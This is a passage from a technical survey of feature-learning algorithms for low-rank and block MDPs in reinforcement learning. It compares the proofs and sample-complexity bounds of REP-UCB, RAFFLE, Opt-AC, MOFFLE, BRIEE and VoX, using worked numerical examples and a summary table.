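Let π_n be the policy that the planner chooses in round n. Its value V̂ is at least that of the optimal policy, which in turn is almost at least the true optimal value. The loss from using π_n is therefore at most the amount by which the learner overestimates π_n, plus the small error above. The simulation lemma, this time along the path of π_n in the real environment, bounds this amount by

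E[b̂ + 2f/(1-γ)] / (1-γ).

The factor 2/(1-γ) appears because bonuses of up to 2 per step can add up to that much over an episode.

Uehara and colleagues now apply the one-step-back inequality to the true transition law, once with g = b̂ and once with g = f. The features in the inequality are then φ*, and the matrix is

Σ* = λI + the sum of E[φ*φ*ᵀ] over all earlier policies.

The agent cannot compute Σ*, but the proof can use it. Since φ* never changes, Σ* only grows, so the elliptical potential argument applies and the widths √(φ*ᵀΣ*⁻¹φ*) add up to at most about √(dN) over N rounds.

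The learned features still appear in the average of b̂² over past data, but only those of the current round matter there. Summed over the pairs in D,

Σ φ̂ᵀΣ̂⁻¹φ̂ = trace(Σ̂⁻¹(Σ̂ - λI)) ≤ d,

whatever φ̂ happens to be. The sum of b̂² is thus at most dα², and the loss in round n is at most of order

√(A·d·(A+d²)·L) · E√(φ*ᵀΣ*⁻¹φ*) / (1-γ)².

Adding up the losses and dividing by N shows that the average falls below ε after about d²A(A+d²)L/(ε²(1-γ)⁴) rounds. Uehara and colleagues simplify A+d² to the larger A·d². Each round takes about 1/(1-γ) steps, so the bound they report is

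d⁴A² · log(|Φ||Υ|/δ) / (ε²(1-γ)⁵),

where the unit is single steps in the environment. For d = 5, A = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 it comes to 10^11 before the logarithm. FLAMBE's bound for the same numbers and a horizon of 10 was about 2·10^42. The simplification costs little here, since the unsimplified product d²A(A+d²) is 2,900 and d⁴A² is 10,000.

The theorem concerns the policies that the planner finds. It does not bound the reward that the agent loses during training, because the agent ends every training roll-in with two random actions. REP-LCB, a companion algorithm for fixed datasets, where the agent cannot explore, subtracts the same bonus from the reward.

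### RAFFLE: capped values and a stopping rule

The factor 2/(1-γ) in REP-UCB's proof is avoidable. RAFFLE, by Cheng and colleagues, works with a fixed horizon H and no reward, so the agent plans for the bonus alone. Each round consists of H episodes, one for each step h. The agent follows its latest policy to step h-1, takes random actions at steps h-1 and h, and records the second of the two transitions. The planner uses capped action-values,

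Q̂_h(x,a) = min{1, b̂_h(x,a) + E_P̂[V̂_{h+1}(x')]}.

If the total reward of an episode is at most 1, a wrong model's estimate of a policy's value is off by at most 1, so the sum of bonuses never needs to exceed 1. With this cap, the model's error at each step is multiplied by at most 1, rather than by a factor of order H as in REP-UCB. This reduces the number of samples by a factor of H².

Cheng and colleagues prove that for every policy and every reward function, the policy's values in the learned and the true model differ by at most V̂ + √(A·L/n), where V̂ is the policy's capped value for the bonus. The policy with the largest V̂ is therefore the natural one to explore with next, and its V̂ also limits the model's error for all other policies. RAFFLE stops as soon as

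2V̂ + 2√(A·L/n) ≤ ε.

The agent can check this condition itself, and it ends with one model usable for any reward, whereas REP-UCB returns a mixture of all its policies. The condition must eventually hold because the largest values over N rounds add up to at most about H·d·√(A(d²+A)N), so they cannot all stay above ε/2. It therefore holds within about H²d²A(d²+A)/ε² rounds. Each round takes H episodes, which gives the bound of H³d²A(d²+A)/ε² episodes.

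If the reward can be as high as 1 at every step, the total can reach H, so an error of ε corresponds to ε/H on the normalised scale. This multiplies the bounds by H². Huang and colleagues therefore list RAFFLE's bound as H⁵d⁴A²/ε², again with A+d² simplified to A·d², and REP-UCB's as H⁷d⁴A²/ε².

Many different φ̂ can produce the same transition probabilities, so an accurate model does not guarantee accurate features. Cheng and colleagues therefore add an optional last stage to RAFFLE that requires no further interaction. It computes the action-values of many made-up rewards in the learned model, then fits features in which all these values are linear. These features are close to the true ones up to a linear transformation, but only if a single policy reaches every state with some minimum density and the made-up rewards vary in all d directions. The first condition is a strong form of reachability,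 which the rest of RAFFLE does not need.

### The least that unknown features can cost

Cheng and colleagues also prove the first lower bound for low-rank MDPs. In the worst case, any algorithm needs on the order of HdA/ε² episodes.

Their example extends the tree that Darwiche Domingues and colleagues used for tabular problems, in which the agent must find one rewarding combination of time step, leaf and action. In the new version, two actions lead down the tree, and every other action inside it leads to a side state with a mediocre reward. At the leaves, every action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, except for one action at one leaf and one time step, which reaches the good state with probability 1/2 + 2ε. The number of actions can be arbitrarily large, and d equals the number of states.

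At a leaf, the last two coordinates of an ordinary action's feature vector are both 1/2, while those of the special action are 1/2 + 2ε and 1/2 - 2ε. An agent that knew φ could identify the special action by its features, but without φ it has to try about HdA combinations.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that learning with unknown features is strictly harder than learning in a linear MDP, where the features are known. However, they compare their lower bound, of order HdA/ε², with an upper bound of order d³H⁴/ε² for linear MDPs, and the lower bound is larger only if A exceeds d²H³. For d = 5 and H = 10, this requires more than 25,000 actions, although sharper bounds for linear MDPs lower the threshold. RAFFLE's sample bound also scales as 1/ε² and, when d² is larger than A, grows linearly with the number of actions, as the lower bound does. It still exceeds the lower bound by a factor of at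 least d³H².

### Opt-AC: a smaller bonus

An actor-critic method alternates between a critic, which estimates the action-values of the current policy, and an actor, which uses the estimates to improve the policy. Opt-AC (optimistic actor-critic), by Huang and colleagues, runs this procedure inside the learned model in place of a planner. It assumes a known reward between 0 and 1 at each step. In every round:

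1. The learner fits the model to windows of two consecutive transitions, (x_j, a_j, x_{j+1}, a_{j+1}, x_{j+2}), by maximising the joint likelihood of both transitions.
2. It computes Σ̂ from the learned features of the starting pairs (x_j,a_j), with λ = 1/d, and sets the bonus to 3H·min(α√(φ̂ᵀΣ̂⁻¹φ̂), 1). There is no bonus at step H.
3. It chooses the policy backwards, from step H to step 1. At step h the later policies are already fixed. The critic estimates the action-values that result from them, bonus included, and truncates each value at H-h+1, the most reward the agent can still collect. The actor takes the action with the highest estimate.
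4. For each j from 1 to H-1, the agent starts a new episode, follows the new policy until step j, takes random actions at steps j and j+1, and records the window.

If the critic were exact, part 3 would be ordinary dynamic programming with capped values, except that each call only has to evaluate a fixed policy. Huang and colleagues reduce this task to regression and rank it as the least demanding of the usual oracles.

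Opt-AC's bound is H⁵d³A²·log(|Φ||Υ|/δ)/ε² episodes, a factor of d below the simplified bound for RAFFLE. The saving comes from the bonus coefficient α. In REP-UCB and RAFFLE, α² is of order (d²+A)L, and the d² comes entirely from the term λd, because λ has to be of order d·L for Σ̂ to match its expectation. Opt-AC's proof applies the one-step-back inequality to Σ̂ directly, so at this point there is no expectation to match. Let X_i be the starting pairs of the recorded windows. Then

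wᵀΣ̂w = λ‖w‖² + Σ_i (E_P̂[f | X_i])² ≤ λd + A · Σ_i E_P̂[f² | X_i],

where the last average is over a random action. With λ = 1/d, the first term is just 1.

The remaining sum measures the error of the second transition at the states that the learned model predicts after X_i, which may differ from the real ones. A fit to single transitions controls the error only at real states, so REP-UCB's proof needs an extra step to bound the error at predicted states. Fitting both transitions of a window together makes that step unnecessary. If the model's distribution over whole windows is close to the true one in Hellinger distance, its second transition must be accurate on average even when the model generates the state in between. The sum is then of order L, and α drops from √((d²+A)L) to √(A·L). For d = 50 and A = 4, the factor multiplying √L falls from about 50 to 2.

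The proof for Opt-AC still compares Σ̂ with an expectation later on, when Huang and colleagues bound the average bonus under the past policies. This comparison adds a term of order d²L. Keeping the terms separate in both proofs gives a dependence on d and A of d²A(A+d²) for RAFFLE and d²A(A+d) for Opt-AC. With A = 4, the second is smaller by a factor of 46 when d = 50, but only by a factor of about 3 when d = 5. The improvement largely disappears when A exceeds d².

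### What Opt-AC assumes

Like the other two algorithms, Opt-AC needs finitely many actions and a finite class that contains the true model, and every candidate must be a valid, normalised transition law. The initial state must be fixed. The critic brings a further condition, because its estimates are accurate only on average over some distribution ρ of state-action pairs, from which the learner must be able to draw samples. Huang and colleagues assume that there is a constant C such that

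(probability that the optimal policy is in x at step h in the learned model) / A ≤ C · ρ(x,a)

for every pair (x,a), every step and every model that the learner fits along the way. If ρ missed states that the optimal policy passes through, the critic could be badly wrong there without any sign of it in its average error.

The constant C determines how accurate the critic has to be, but does not affect the number of real episodes. The critic's error must be within ε/(4CAH), so the learner needs to know an upper bound on C. Huang and colleagues call the condition mild and suggest a uniform ρ when the state space is compact. That may be reasonable for a few joint angles, but not for images. Suppose the robot's 2,000 images are 10-by-10 grids of black and white pixels. A uniform ρ gives each possible grid a probability of about 10^-30, while at least one of the robot's images has probability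 1/2,000 or more. C is then above 10^26, and the critic would have to be impossibly accurate. REP-UCB and RAFFLE leave planning to an oracle and have no such condition.

The theorem also covers only the backward update in part 3. Practical actor-critic methods slightly improve the previous policy in every round. Huang and colleagues test a version of Opt-AC that does the same, but they leave open a proof for such updates and one for environments that are only approximately low-rank.

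As of early December 2026, Opt-AC's sample bound appears to be the lowest for algorithms of this type. The newest work extends these algorithms to constrained problems, where the agent must also keep a second quantity, such as safety, above a threshold. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, combine such a constraint with a likelihood fit and a bonus like REP-UCB's. Over K rounds, the policies their algorithm returns have regret of order A·d²·√K/(1-γ)², which corresponds to the same d⁴A²/ε² as before. When they also count random exploratory actions, which matter if a robot can damage something while it learns, their best bound grows as K^(3/4). A model-free algorithm in *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) also has regret of order K^(3/4).

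## Learning features without modelling the next observation

PCID, HOMER and MusIK work only in block MDPs. FLAMBE and its successors need a class Υ that contains the true μ. Predicting the past does not remove the need for Υ in a general low-rank MDP, because the emission probability does not cancel as it does in a block MDP, so the best guess about the previous action depends on μ(x').

The learner can still predict forwards without modelling μ if it predicts numbers computed from the next observation instead of the observation itself. As in a linear MDP, the expected next value of any function f with values between 0 and 1 is ⟨φ*(x,a), w_f⟩, for some vector w_f of length at most √d. For a given f, w_f contains everything the learner needs to know about μ*, and the learner can estimate its d entries by linear regression. Modi and colleagues used this fact to build the first model-free algorithm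 for learning features in low-rank MDPs.

### The min-max objective

With good features, linear regression can predict the next-step value of many different functions f. Modi and colleagues call these functions discriminators and collect them in a class F. Ideally, the learner would solve

min_φ max_f min_w E[(⟨φ(x,a), w⟩ - E[f(x')|x,a])²],

where φ ranges over Φ and f over F. The true features reach the minimum of zero, whatever F contains.

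In the two-room example, let f be 1 for images of room 2 and 0 for images of room 1. In room 1, the expected next value of f is 0.1 after "stay" and 0.8 after "go". In room 2, it is 0.9 after "stay" and 0.3 after "go". If a decoder merges the rooms, its features distinguish only the two actions. The best predictions are then 0.5 for "stay" and 0.55 for "go", with a mean squared error of about 0.11, so this f can be used to detect the bad decoder. A constant function can't be used this way, so F has to be rich enough to include functions that can.

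### The double-sampling problem

The learner cannot compute this objective, because it does not know E[f(x')|x,a]. It has only one next state for each recorded pair, and if it replaces the expectation by f(x'), the loss becomes

E[(⟨φ,w⟩ - f(x'))²] = E[(⟨φ,w⟩ - E[f(x')|x,a])²] + E[Var(f(x')|x,a)].

The variance term does not depend on φ or w, so it does not change the solution in ordinary regression. But it does depend on f, so maximizing over F may pick the noisiest function instead of the one that φ predicts worst.

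Suppose F contains two functions. At the next state, the value of the first is a fair coin flip between 0 and 1, with variance 0.25, and the value of the second has no noise. Two feature maps can both predict the coin flip's mean of 1/2, but one predicts the second function perfectly and the other has a squared error of 0.2. The largest loss is 0.25 for both maps because it comes from the coin flip, so a learner that compares only this loss cannot tell which map is better.

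Two independent next states x' and x'' sampled from the same state-action pair would solve the problem, because the product (⟨φ,w⟩ - f(x'))·(⟨φ,w⟩ - f(x'')) has the right expected value. This is why the problem is called double sampling. But an agent that sees images can rarely return to exactly the same state to draw the second sample.

Modi and colleagues estimate the variance instead. No predictor of f(x') can have a lower expected squared loss than the conditional mean, and this mean is linear in φ*, which belongs to Φ. The average variance is therefore the lowest loss that any candidate in Φ can achieve. Let L(φ,w,f) be the average of (⟨φ,w⟩ - f(x'))² over the data. The corrected objective is

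min_φ max_f { min_w L(φ,w,f) - min_{φ̃,w̃} L(φ̃,w̃,f) },

where φ̃ also ranges over Φ. In the example, the correction subtracts 0.25 from both maps' losses for the coin flip and nothing from their losses for the second function. The largest excess loss is then 0 for the good map and 0.2 for the bad one.

### Alternating between features and discriminators

The nested optimisation is hard to solve directly, so Modi and colleagues build up a list of discriminators one at a time:

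1. The learner fits φ, with a separate weight vector for each discriminator on the list, by minimising the sum of the squared losses. This step needs no correction, since the variances are fixed once the discriminators are.
2. With φ fixed, it searches F for the discriminator with the largest excess loss. If this loss is below a threshold ε_tol, the learner stops and returns φ. Otherwise it adds the discriminator to the list and goes back to the first step.

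The number of rounds is limited because each discriminator f corresponds to a vector w_f with only d coordinates. If the current features predict every f_i on the list with weights w_i, and a new discriminator f satisfies w_f = Σ c_i·w_{f_i}, then the features also predict f, with weights Σ c_i·w_i. So any discriminator they fail to predict has a w_f outside the span of the earlier vectors, which can happen at most d times if the predictions are perfect.

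Real predictions have small errors, and large coefficients c_i magnify them, so counting dimensions exactly no longer works. Modi and colleagues instead apply an elliptical potential argument to the vectors w_f, which belong to the true environment and do not change when φ does, much like the true features in REP-UCB's proof. For discriminators with values between 0 and 1, the alternation stops within 52d²/ε_tol rounds. However, the weights on the learned features may need a norm of order √(d³/ε_tol), which raises the number of samples required.

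### How MOFFLE explores

Modi and colleagues' algorithm, MOFFLE (model-free feature learning and exploration), alternates between learning features and finding policies that cover them, one step at a time. Its planner resembles FLAMBE's elliptical planner, but it has no model to simulate episodes, so it evaluates policies by regression on recorded transitions. Because it reuses old data this way, the agent has to change its data-collection policy only about H times.

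The goal is to reach every latent variable z at step h+1 about as often as possible. The probability of z given (x_h,a_h) may not be linear in any candidate features. But if the action at step h is random, the expected value of this probability, seen from step h-1, is linear in φ*_{h-1}. The discriminators are therefore functions of the form

f(x) = average over actions a of ⟨φ(x,a), θ⟩, clipped to lie between 0 and 1,

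for every φ in Φ and every θ up to a certain length. Since Φ contains the true features, F contains the function that matters, and the learner needs no separate assumption about F. Features learned for step h-2 can predict this function one step ahead. So the agent covers all directions of φ̂_{h-2} and then acts at random at steps h-1 and h. A third random action, at step h+1, supplies data on every action there.

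The proof bounds the highest probability with which any policy π can reach z by

max_π P_π(z) ≤ (κ/2)·P_ρ(z) + η/2,

where ρ is the exploratory policy, κ is of order dA⁴/η, and the last term absorbs all approximation errors. Under reachability the left-hand side is at least η, so the error term is at most half of it, and P_ρ(z) must be at least 1/κ of the maximum. If no policy reached z with probability above η/2, the inequality would hold even for an exploratory policy that never reached z.

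After exploration, MOFFLE learns a second feature map for planning. The discriminators for this step have the form max_a (R(x,a) + ⟨φ(x,a),θ⟩), clipped to [0,H], where R is any reward function in a given class ℛ. They include every value function that fitted Q-iteration, a form of backward regression, could produce with the learned features. The agent can then plan for any reward in ℛ without new data.

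If an oracle solves the corrected objective exactly, MOFFLE needs on the order of

H⁶d¹¹A¹⁴·log(|Φ|/δ)/η⁵ + H⁷d³A⁵·log(|Φ||ℛ|/δ)/(ε²η)

episodes. With the alternating method, the first term grows with A³² and 1/η¹¹ and the second with 1/ε⁶. For ten actions, the larger exponent of A alone multiplies the first term by 10¹⁸. Modi and colleagues expect that better proofs would lower these exponents.

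### An exact solution for small feature classes

If Φ is small enough to go through candidate by candidate, the learner can solve a version of the objective exactly. Modi and colleagues drop the clipping, so that each discriminator is linear in θ, and add a ridge penalty to the regressions, which gives the best w in closed form. For n transitions, let X be the matrix whose rows are the vectors φ(x,a). The regression residuals are then M(φ) times the vector of values f(x'), with

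M(φ) = I - X(XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ/n.

If X' contains the averaged features φ' of the next states, that vector is X'θ, and the excess loss becomes

θᵀX'ᵀ(M(φ)ᵀM(φ) - M(φ̃)ᵀM(φ̃))X'θ.

For fixed φ, φ̃ and φ', the worst θ is the leading eigenvector of a d × d matrix, scaled to the maximum length. The learner solves one small eigenvector problem for every triple of candidates, which means a billion problems if Φ has 1,000 members. The number of samples still depends on the size of Φ only through log|Φ|, raised to the fifth power, but the first term of the bound now contains A⁵⁰ and 1/η¹⁷. This version returns only an exploratory dataset, so the learner has to search all of Φ again to plan for a reward.

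### BRIEE: bonuses without a fitted likelihood

Zhang and colleagues use the same alternating procedure in BRIEE (block-structured representation learning with interleaved explore exploit), but replace MOFFLE's exploration phase with bonuses like those of REP-UCB. Each round has four parts:

1. For every step h, the agent follows its latest policy to step h, takes a random action and records the transition in a dataset D_h. In another episode it stops following the policy at step h-1, takes two random actions, and records the second transition in D'_h.
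2. The learner refits φ̂_h to both datasets by the alternating procedure.
3. It computes REP-UCB's bonus from the pairs in D_h. With one-hot features, the width √(φ̂ᵀΣ̂⁻¹φ̂) is 1/√(λ + N(ẑ,a)), where N(ẑ,a) counts how often the agent took action a in decoded state ẑ.
4. It computes the next policy by least-squares value iteration with the reward plus the bonus.

The agent can use an informative reward from the start, which HOMER cannot do, and it learns all steps at once.

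BRIEE's proof requires two groups of discriminators. The first group contains the value functions, including bonuses, that part 4 can produce. In a block MDP, the bonus has a single value for each decoded state and action, so it is linear in the one-hot features. The second group contains differences between two linear functions, ⟨φ(x,a),θ⟩ - ⟨φ'(x,a),θ'⟩, averaged over actions. These differences represent the error in using the learned features to predict the optimal value function one step later, which is the error that the one-step-back inequality has to bound.

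### The model inside a model-free method

Although BRIEE never fits the distribution of the next image, Zhang and colleagues analyse it as if it planned in a model. Regression predicts the value of f after (x,a) by a weighted sum of the values f(x') in the data. One can read the weights as transition probabilities:

P̂(x'|x,a) = φ̂(x,a)ᵀΣ̂⁻¹ · (sum of φ̂(x_i,a_i) over all recorded transitions that led to x'),

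where Σ̂ now includes the pairs from both datasets. With one-hot features this is N(ẑ,a,x')/(N(ẑ,a) + λ), the share of transitions from the same decoded state and action that led to x'. If there are 50 such transitions, all to different images, and λ is 1, each image has probability 1/51. The total is slightly below 1, which does not affect the proof.

P̂ can accurately predict the average of every discriminator, which is all that planning requires. It is useless as a model of images, because it gives probability zero to every image the agent has not yet seen. With continuous observations, its total variation distance from the true distribution is therefore as large as possible. The policy from part 4 is exactly the optimal policy in P̂ with the bonus added, so the argument for REP-UCB applies, with prediction errors on discriminators in place of total variation. BRIEE therefore needs no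 reachability assumption, like REP-UCB.

The argument requires P̂ to be non-negative. One-hot features ensure this because every weight is a count, but other features do not. Suppose λ is negligible and the data contain two transitions, the first from a pair with features (1,0) and the second from a pair with features (1/2,1/2). The vector (0,1) is twice the second feature vector minus the first, so for a pair with features (0,1), regression assigns a "probability" of -1 to the next state of the first transition and 2 to that of the second. Policies then have negative occupancies in the model, and an upper bound on the error in each state no longer bounds the average error.

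Zhang and colleagues describe this as perhaps the only step that does not extend beyond block MDPs. Their proof also uses one-hot features to ensure that the discriminator class contains the bonus, but a larger class might make them unnecessary for this. The algorithm itself runs with any features, and in their experiments it also worked in a low-rank environment without block structure.

BRIEE's bound is of order

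H⁹A¹⁴S⁸·log|Φ|/ε⁴

episodes. The fourth power of ε comes from the feature learning. In REP-UCB the squared model error falls as 1/n, and the bonus coefficient α, whose square is of order n times this error, stays constant up to logarithms. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for the alternating procedure falls only as 1/√n, so α has to grow as n^(1/4). The average loss, which is of order α/√n, then falls as n^(-1/4), and halving ε takes 16 times as many episodes.

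### Barycentric spanners

Neither result covers a general low-rank MDP in which some latent variables are hard to reach. Mhammedi and colleagues solve this case by replacing the elliptical planner and the bonuses with a *barycentric spanner*, which Baruch Awerbuch and Robert Kleinberg introduced for online optimisation. A set of d vectors from a set W is a (C,ε)-approximate barycentric spanner if every vector in W is within ε of a linear combination of those d vectors with coefficients between -C and C.

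For example, let W consist of (1,0), (0.9,0.1) and (0,1). The first two vectors span the plane, but (0,1) is then ten times the second minus nine times the first, so any measurement errors would be multiplied by about ten. With (1,0) and (0,1) as the spanner, no coefficient exceeds 1.

For exploration, W is the set of average feature vectors E_π[φ*(x,a)] that policies can produce at step h. The probability (or density) with which π reaches a state x' at the next step is the inner product of this vector with μ*(x'). If d policies π_1, ..., π_d form a spanner, then

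d^π(x') ≤ dC · max_i d^{π_i}(x') + ε‖μ*(x')‖.

If d^π(x') is at least 2ε‖μ*(x')‖, the error term is at most half of the left-hand side, so one of the d policies reaches x' at least 1/(2dC) times as often as π does. With d = 5 and C = 2, for every such state, at least one of the five policies reaches it at least a twentieth as often as the best policy for that state.

The agent can find a spanner by looking for d vectors that enclose a large volume. If w = Σ β_i·w_i, replacing w_i by w multiplies the volume by |β_i|. When no replacement more than doubles the volume, all coefficients are at most 2 in size. If the other d-1 vectors are fixed, the volume is |⟨θ,w⟩| for some vector θ. The best replacement is therefore the average feature vector of a policy that is optimal for the reward ⟨θ,φ(x,a)⟩ or its negative at step h, which the agent can find by ordinary reinforcement learning. About d·log(d/ε)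 such searches are enough.

The searches are inexact, so Mhammedi and colleagues move each vector they find slightly further along θ. Otherwise, if W were very thin in some direction, the errors could exceed the differences between policies.

### SpanRL and VoX

Mhammedi and colleagues' current algorithm is VoX (volumetric exploration). The version they presented at NeurIPS 2023 had the name SpanRL. Both build policy covers step by step:

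1. The agent follows a random policy from the cover for step h, takes a random action and records the transition. The learner fits φ̂_h by the alternating procedure, with discriminators of the form max_a ⟨θ,φ(x,a)⟩, where θ has length at most 1.
2. The agent computes d policies whose average learned features at step h form a spanner. For each search it uses policy search by dynamic programming, which relies on the covers for steps 1 to h. It estimates the average features from new episodes.
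3. These d policies, each followed by a random action at step h+1, form the cover for step h+2.

The cover is for step h+2 because of what φ̂_h can predict. Take any state x'' at that step. From a state x at step h+1, the best action reaches x'' with density

max_a ⟨φ*(x,a), μ*(x'')⟩ = ‖μ*(x'')‖ · max_a ⟨θ,φ*(x,a)⟩, with θ = μ*(x'')/‖μ*(x'')‖.

The last factor is one of the discriminators, so its expected value is nearly linear in φ̂_h. The spanner policies therefore bring the agent to states from which it can reach x'' about as well as possible, and taking a random action there lowers the probability of reaching x'' by at most a factor of A.

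The features still predict well only on average, as in BRIEE and MOFFLE. But the cover argument compares expected values under whole policies, so errors in individual states matter only through their average. Bonuses depend on the matrix of products φ̂φ̂ᵀ, while spanners involve only the average of the features. Mhammedi and colleagues suggest that this makes spanners more robust, but they leave a deeper explanation open.

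SpanRL assumes that some policy reaches each state x with density at least η‖μ*(x)‖. A cover then misses no states, and an average error on the cover's data remains bounded under any other policy. Mhammedi and colleagues prove that SpanRL finds covers for all steps within about

A⁴d⁹H⁴(d + log|Φ|)/η²

episodes. This form of reachability is much weaker than MOFFLE's. It allows environments where the number of latent variables is exponentially larger than the rank, whereas reachability of every latent variable limits their number to dA²/η².

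VoX drops even this assumption by using the same technique as MusIK's proof, which is a comparison with policies that stop at hard-to-reach states. The comparison requires non-negative rewards, because a policy could do better by stopping if a reward were negative. SpanRL's searches use the reward ⟨θ,φ̂(x,a)⟩, which can be negative, so VoX instead uses max{0, ⟨θ,φ̂(x,a)⟩} and computes a spanner for the corresponding set of truncated features.

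The remaining difficulty was the length of the weights on the learned features, which grows as the required error shrinks in MOFFLE's analysis. With a potential argument based on determinants, Mhammedi and colleagues bound it by a polynomial in d alone, and this also gives a faster rate for the alternating procedure. VoX needs on the order of

A²d¹³H⁶(d + log|Φ|)/ε²

episodes, and its covers reach each state at least 1/(8Ad) times as often as the best policy, except states that no policy reaches with density ε‖μ*(x)‖ or more. The agent can then optimise any reward with a further round of policy search, and the total still grows as 1/ε². An intermediate version had already removed reachability with a different exploration basis, but it needed more samples. VoX was the first efficient algorithm for general low-rank MDPs that requires only Φ.

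### Where contrastive objectives belong

Contrastive methods, such as the noise-contrastive estimation of Zhang, Ren and colleagues, also avoid fitting a normalised distribution. *Contrastive UCB* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a contrastive objective to learn features in low-rank MDPs and in Markov games, which have several agents.

These methods nevertheless fall on the model-based side. If the fake next states come from a distribution ρ, the best classifier depends on the ratio

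P(x'|x,a)/ρ(x') = ⟨φ*(x,a), μ*(x')/ρ(x')⟩,

so the learner needs a second class for the function μ*/ρ. HOMER's classifier can do without one only because, in a block MDP, a decoder and a small table determine the ratio.

The second class may still be easier to choose than one for μ*. With simplex features and fakes drawn from the agent's data, each coordinate of μ*(x')/ρ(x') is the probability that latent variable z produced x', divided by the overall frequency of z. Camera noise that carries no information about z cancels, so the class only has to describe how strongly an image indicates each latent variable. But the frequencies change with the agent's policy, so the class has to contain the correct ratio for every dataset the agent collects.

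## How many samples the two approaches need

All ten algorithms described so far learn from a polynomial number of samples, but their bounds are hard to compare because they refer to different goals and reward scales, and the same letter sometimes means different things. The table gives each bound as proved in the algorithm's own paper, without constants and minor logarithms. L(Φ) is short for log|Φ|, L(Φ,Υ) for log(|Φ||Υ|), and so on. Every row assumes realizability for the classes it lists.

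| Algorithm | Setting and further assumptions | Classes | Goal | Reward at most | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCID | Block; reachability, margin γ, fixed start | G | Policy cover | – | S⁴A⁴H²·L(G)/(εη³γ²) + S²AH³/(ηε²) |
| HOMER | Block; reachability, policy completeness | Φ, Π | Cover and policy | 1 in total | S⁶A³H(S²A+L(Φ))/η³ + S⁵AH⁴·L(Π)/η² + S²AH³·L(Π)/ε² |
| MusIK | Block | Φ | Policy | 1 per step | A²S¹²H⁸(AS³+L(Φ))/ε² |
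| BRIEE | Block | Φ | Policy | 1 in total | H⁹A¹⁴S⁸·L(Φ)/ε⁴ |
| MOFFLE | Low-rank; reachability | Φ, reward class ℛ | Policy for any reward in ℛ | 1 per step | H⁶d¹¹A¹⁴·L(Φ)/η⁵ + H⁷d³A⁵·L(Φ,ℛ)/(ε²η) |
| VoX | Low-rank | Φ | Policy cover | – | A²d¹³H⁶(d+L(Φ))/ε² |
| FLAMBE | Low-rank | Φ, Υ | Accurate model | – | H²²A⁹d⁷·L(Φ,Υ)/ε¹⁰ |
| REP-UCB | Low-rank, discounted | Φ, Υ | Policy | 1 in total | d⁴A²·L(Φ,Υ)/(ε²(1-γ)⁵) |
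| RAFFLE | Low-rank | Φ, Υ | Accurate model and policy | 1 in total | H³d²A(d²+A)/ε² |
| Opt-AC | Low-rank; fixed start, coverage for the critic | Φ, Υ | Policy | 1 per step | H⁵d³A²·L(Φ,Υ)/ε² |

REP-UCB's bound is stated in single steps, and the others are in episodes. S is the number of latent states at one step for PCID and BRIEE, but the total across all steps for MusIK and, on a literal reading, for HOMER. RAFFLE's bound omits logarithmic factors, including the one that depends on the size of the classes.

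The accuracy ε also has several meanings. PCID's theorem holds only for very small ε. With S = 3, A = 10, H = 10, η = 1/2 and γ = 1, the limit is of order 10^-7, so the bound in that row does not apply at ε = 0.1. For FLAMBE, ε is the model's error at each step, and planning can multiply this error by H² if rewards reach 1 per step. For H = 10, the model must therefore be 100 times as accurate as the policy, which increases the sample bound by a factor of 10^20 because it depends on the tenth power of 1/ε.

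### Why published tables disagree

Almost every paper that cites MOFFLE gives a different bound for it. Uehara and colleagues list d⁶A¹³/(ε²η⁵(1-γ)⁵), and Zhang and colleagues list S⁷H⁸A¹³·log|Φ|/min(ε²η, η⁵). Both bounds are probably for an earlier version of the algorithm, which had a different planner. Cheng and colleagues list only the term that depends on ε, H⁵A⁵d³/(ε²η), where d is the number of latent variables. Huang and colleagues list H⁷d¹¹A¹⁴/ε², with no η.

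Merging two terms can also distort a bound. Zhang and colleagues summarise HOMER's bound with a denominator of min(η³, ε²), which is 0.0001 for η = 1/2 and ε = 0.01. In HOMER's own theorem, the exploration term has only η³ = 0.125 in its denominator, so the summary makes that term 1,250 times too large.

Reward scaling accounts for many of the differences in how the bounds depend on H. As with RAFFLE, moving from a total reward of 1 to a reward of 1 per step adds a factor of H². Modi and colleagues seem to mix the two conventions, because they add H² to the bound for the older algorithm OLIVE but not to the one for REP-UCB.

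Scaling can even change the ranking. On the scale of one reward per step, RAFFLE's bound is H⁵d²A(d²+A)/ε². For d = 3 and A = 10, the part that depends on d and A is 1,710, against 2,700 for Opt-AC. Huang and colleagues use the simplified form d⁴A² for RAFFLE, which gives 8,100, so Opt-AC's bound looks three times smaller in their table. For d = 30 and A = 10, Opt-AC's bound is about three times smaller even when compared with RAFFLE's full bound.

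Most tables convert discounted bounds to the finite-horizon setting by replacing 1/(1-γ) with H. This works reasonably well because the two corrections it leaves out roughly cancel. The first is that REP-UCB's bound counts steps, of which an episode has H. The second is that a finite-horizon learner usually has to fit a separate transition law for each step, which requires about H episodes per round.

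### One block MDP, several bounds

Take a block MDP with three latent states at each step, ten actions and a horizon of ten, and let ε be 0.1. BRIEE's bound is

10⁹ · 10¹⁴ · 3⁸ · 10⁴ · log|Φ| ≈ 6.6·10³⁰ · log|Φ|.

With d = S, as in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, REP-UCB's bound is

3⁴ · 10⁵ · 10² · 10² · log(|Φ||Υ|) ≈ 8.1·10¹⁰ · log(|Φ||Υ|).

BRIEE's bound is larger by a factor of about 8·10¹⁹ times log|Φ|/log(|Φ||Υ|). The power of A contributes 10¹² to this factor, the horizon 10⁴, and S and ε about 100 each.

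But d = S requires a richer Φ than BRIEE's class of decoders. If both algorithms receive the same decoders, REP-UCB has d = S·A = 30 and the factor falls to about 8·10¹⁵.

The two bounds would be equal only if log|Υ| were about 8·10¹⁵ times log|Φ|, so the size of Υ cannot offset a factor like this. The more serious drawback of Υ, which the bound does not reflect, is that REP-UCB's guarantee no longer holds if Υ does not contain the true μ.

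Much of the factor comes from the form of BRIEE's proof. Ignoring logarithms, the proof bounds the average loss after N rounds by about H²S²A^3.5/N^(1/4). Solving for N raises the other terms to the fourth power, so A^3.5 becomes A¹⁴. A proof that removed one factor of A from the loss bound would therefore shrink the sample bound by a factor of A⁴, which is 10,000 here, without changing the algorithm.

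Both numbers are proven upper bounds for the worst case. Either may be very loose, so we can't use them to predict which algorithm would learn faster. For a combination lock with 100 steps and ε = 0.5, BRIEE's bound is about 10³⁷·log|Φ| episodes, yet Zhang and colleagues report that BRIEE solves such locks.

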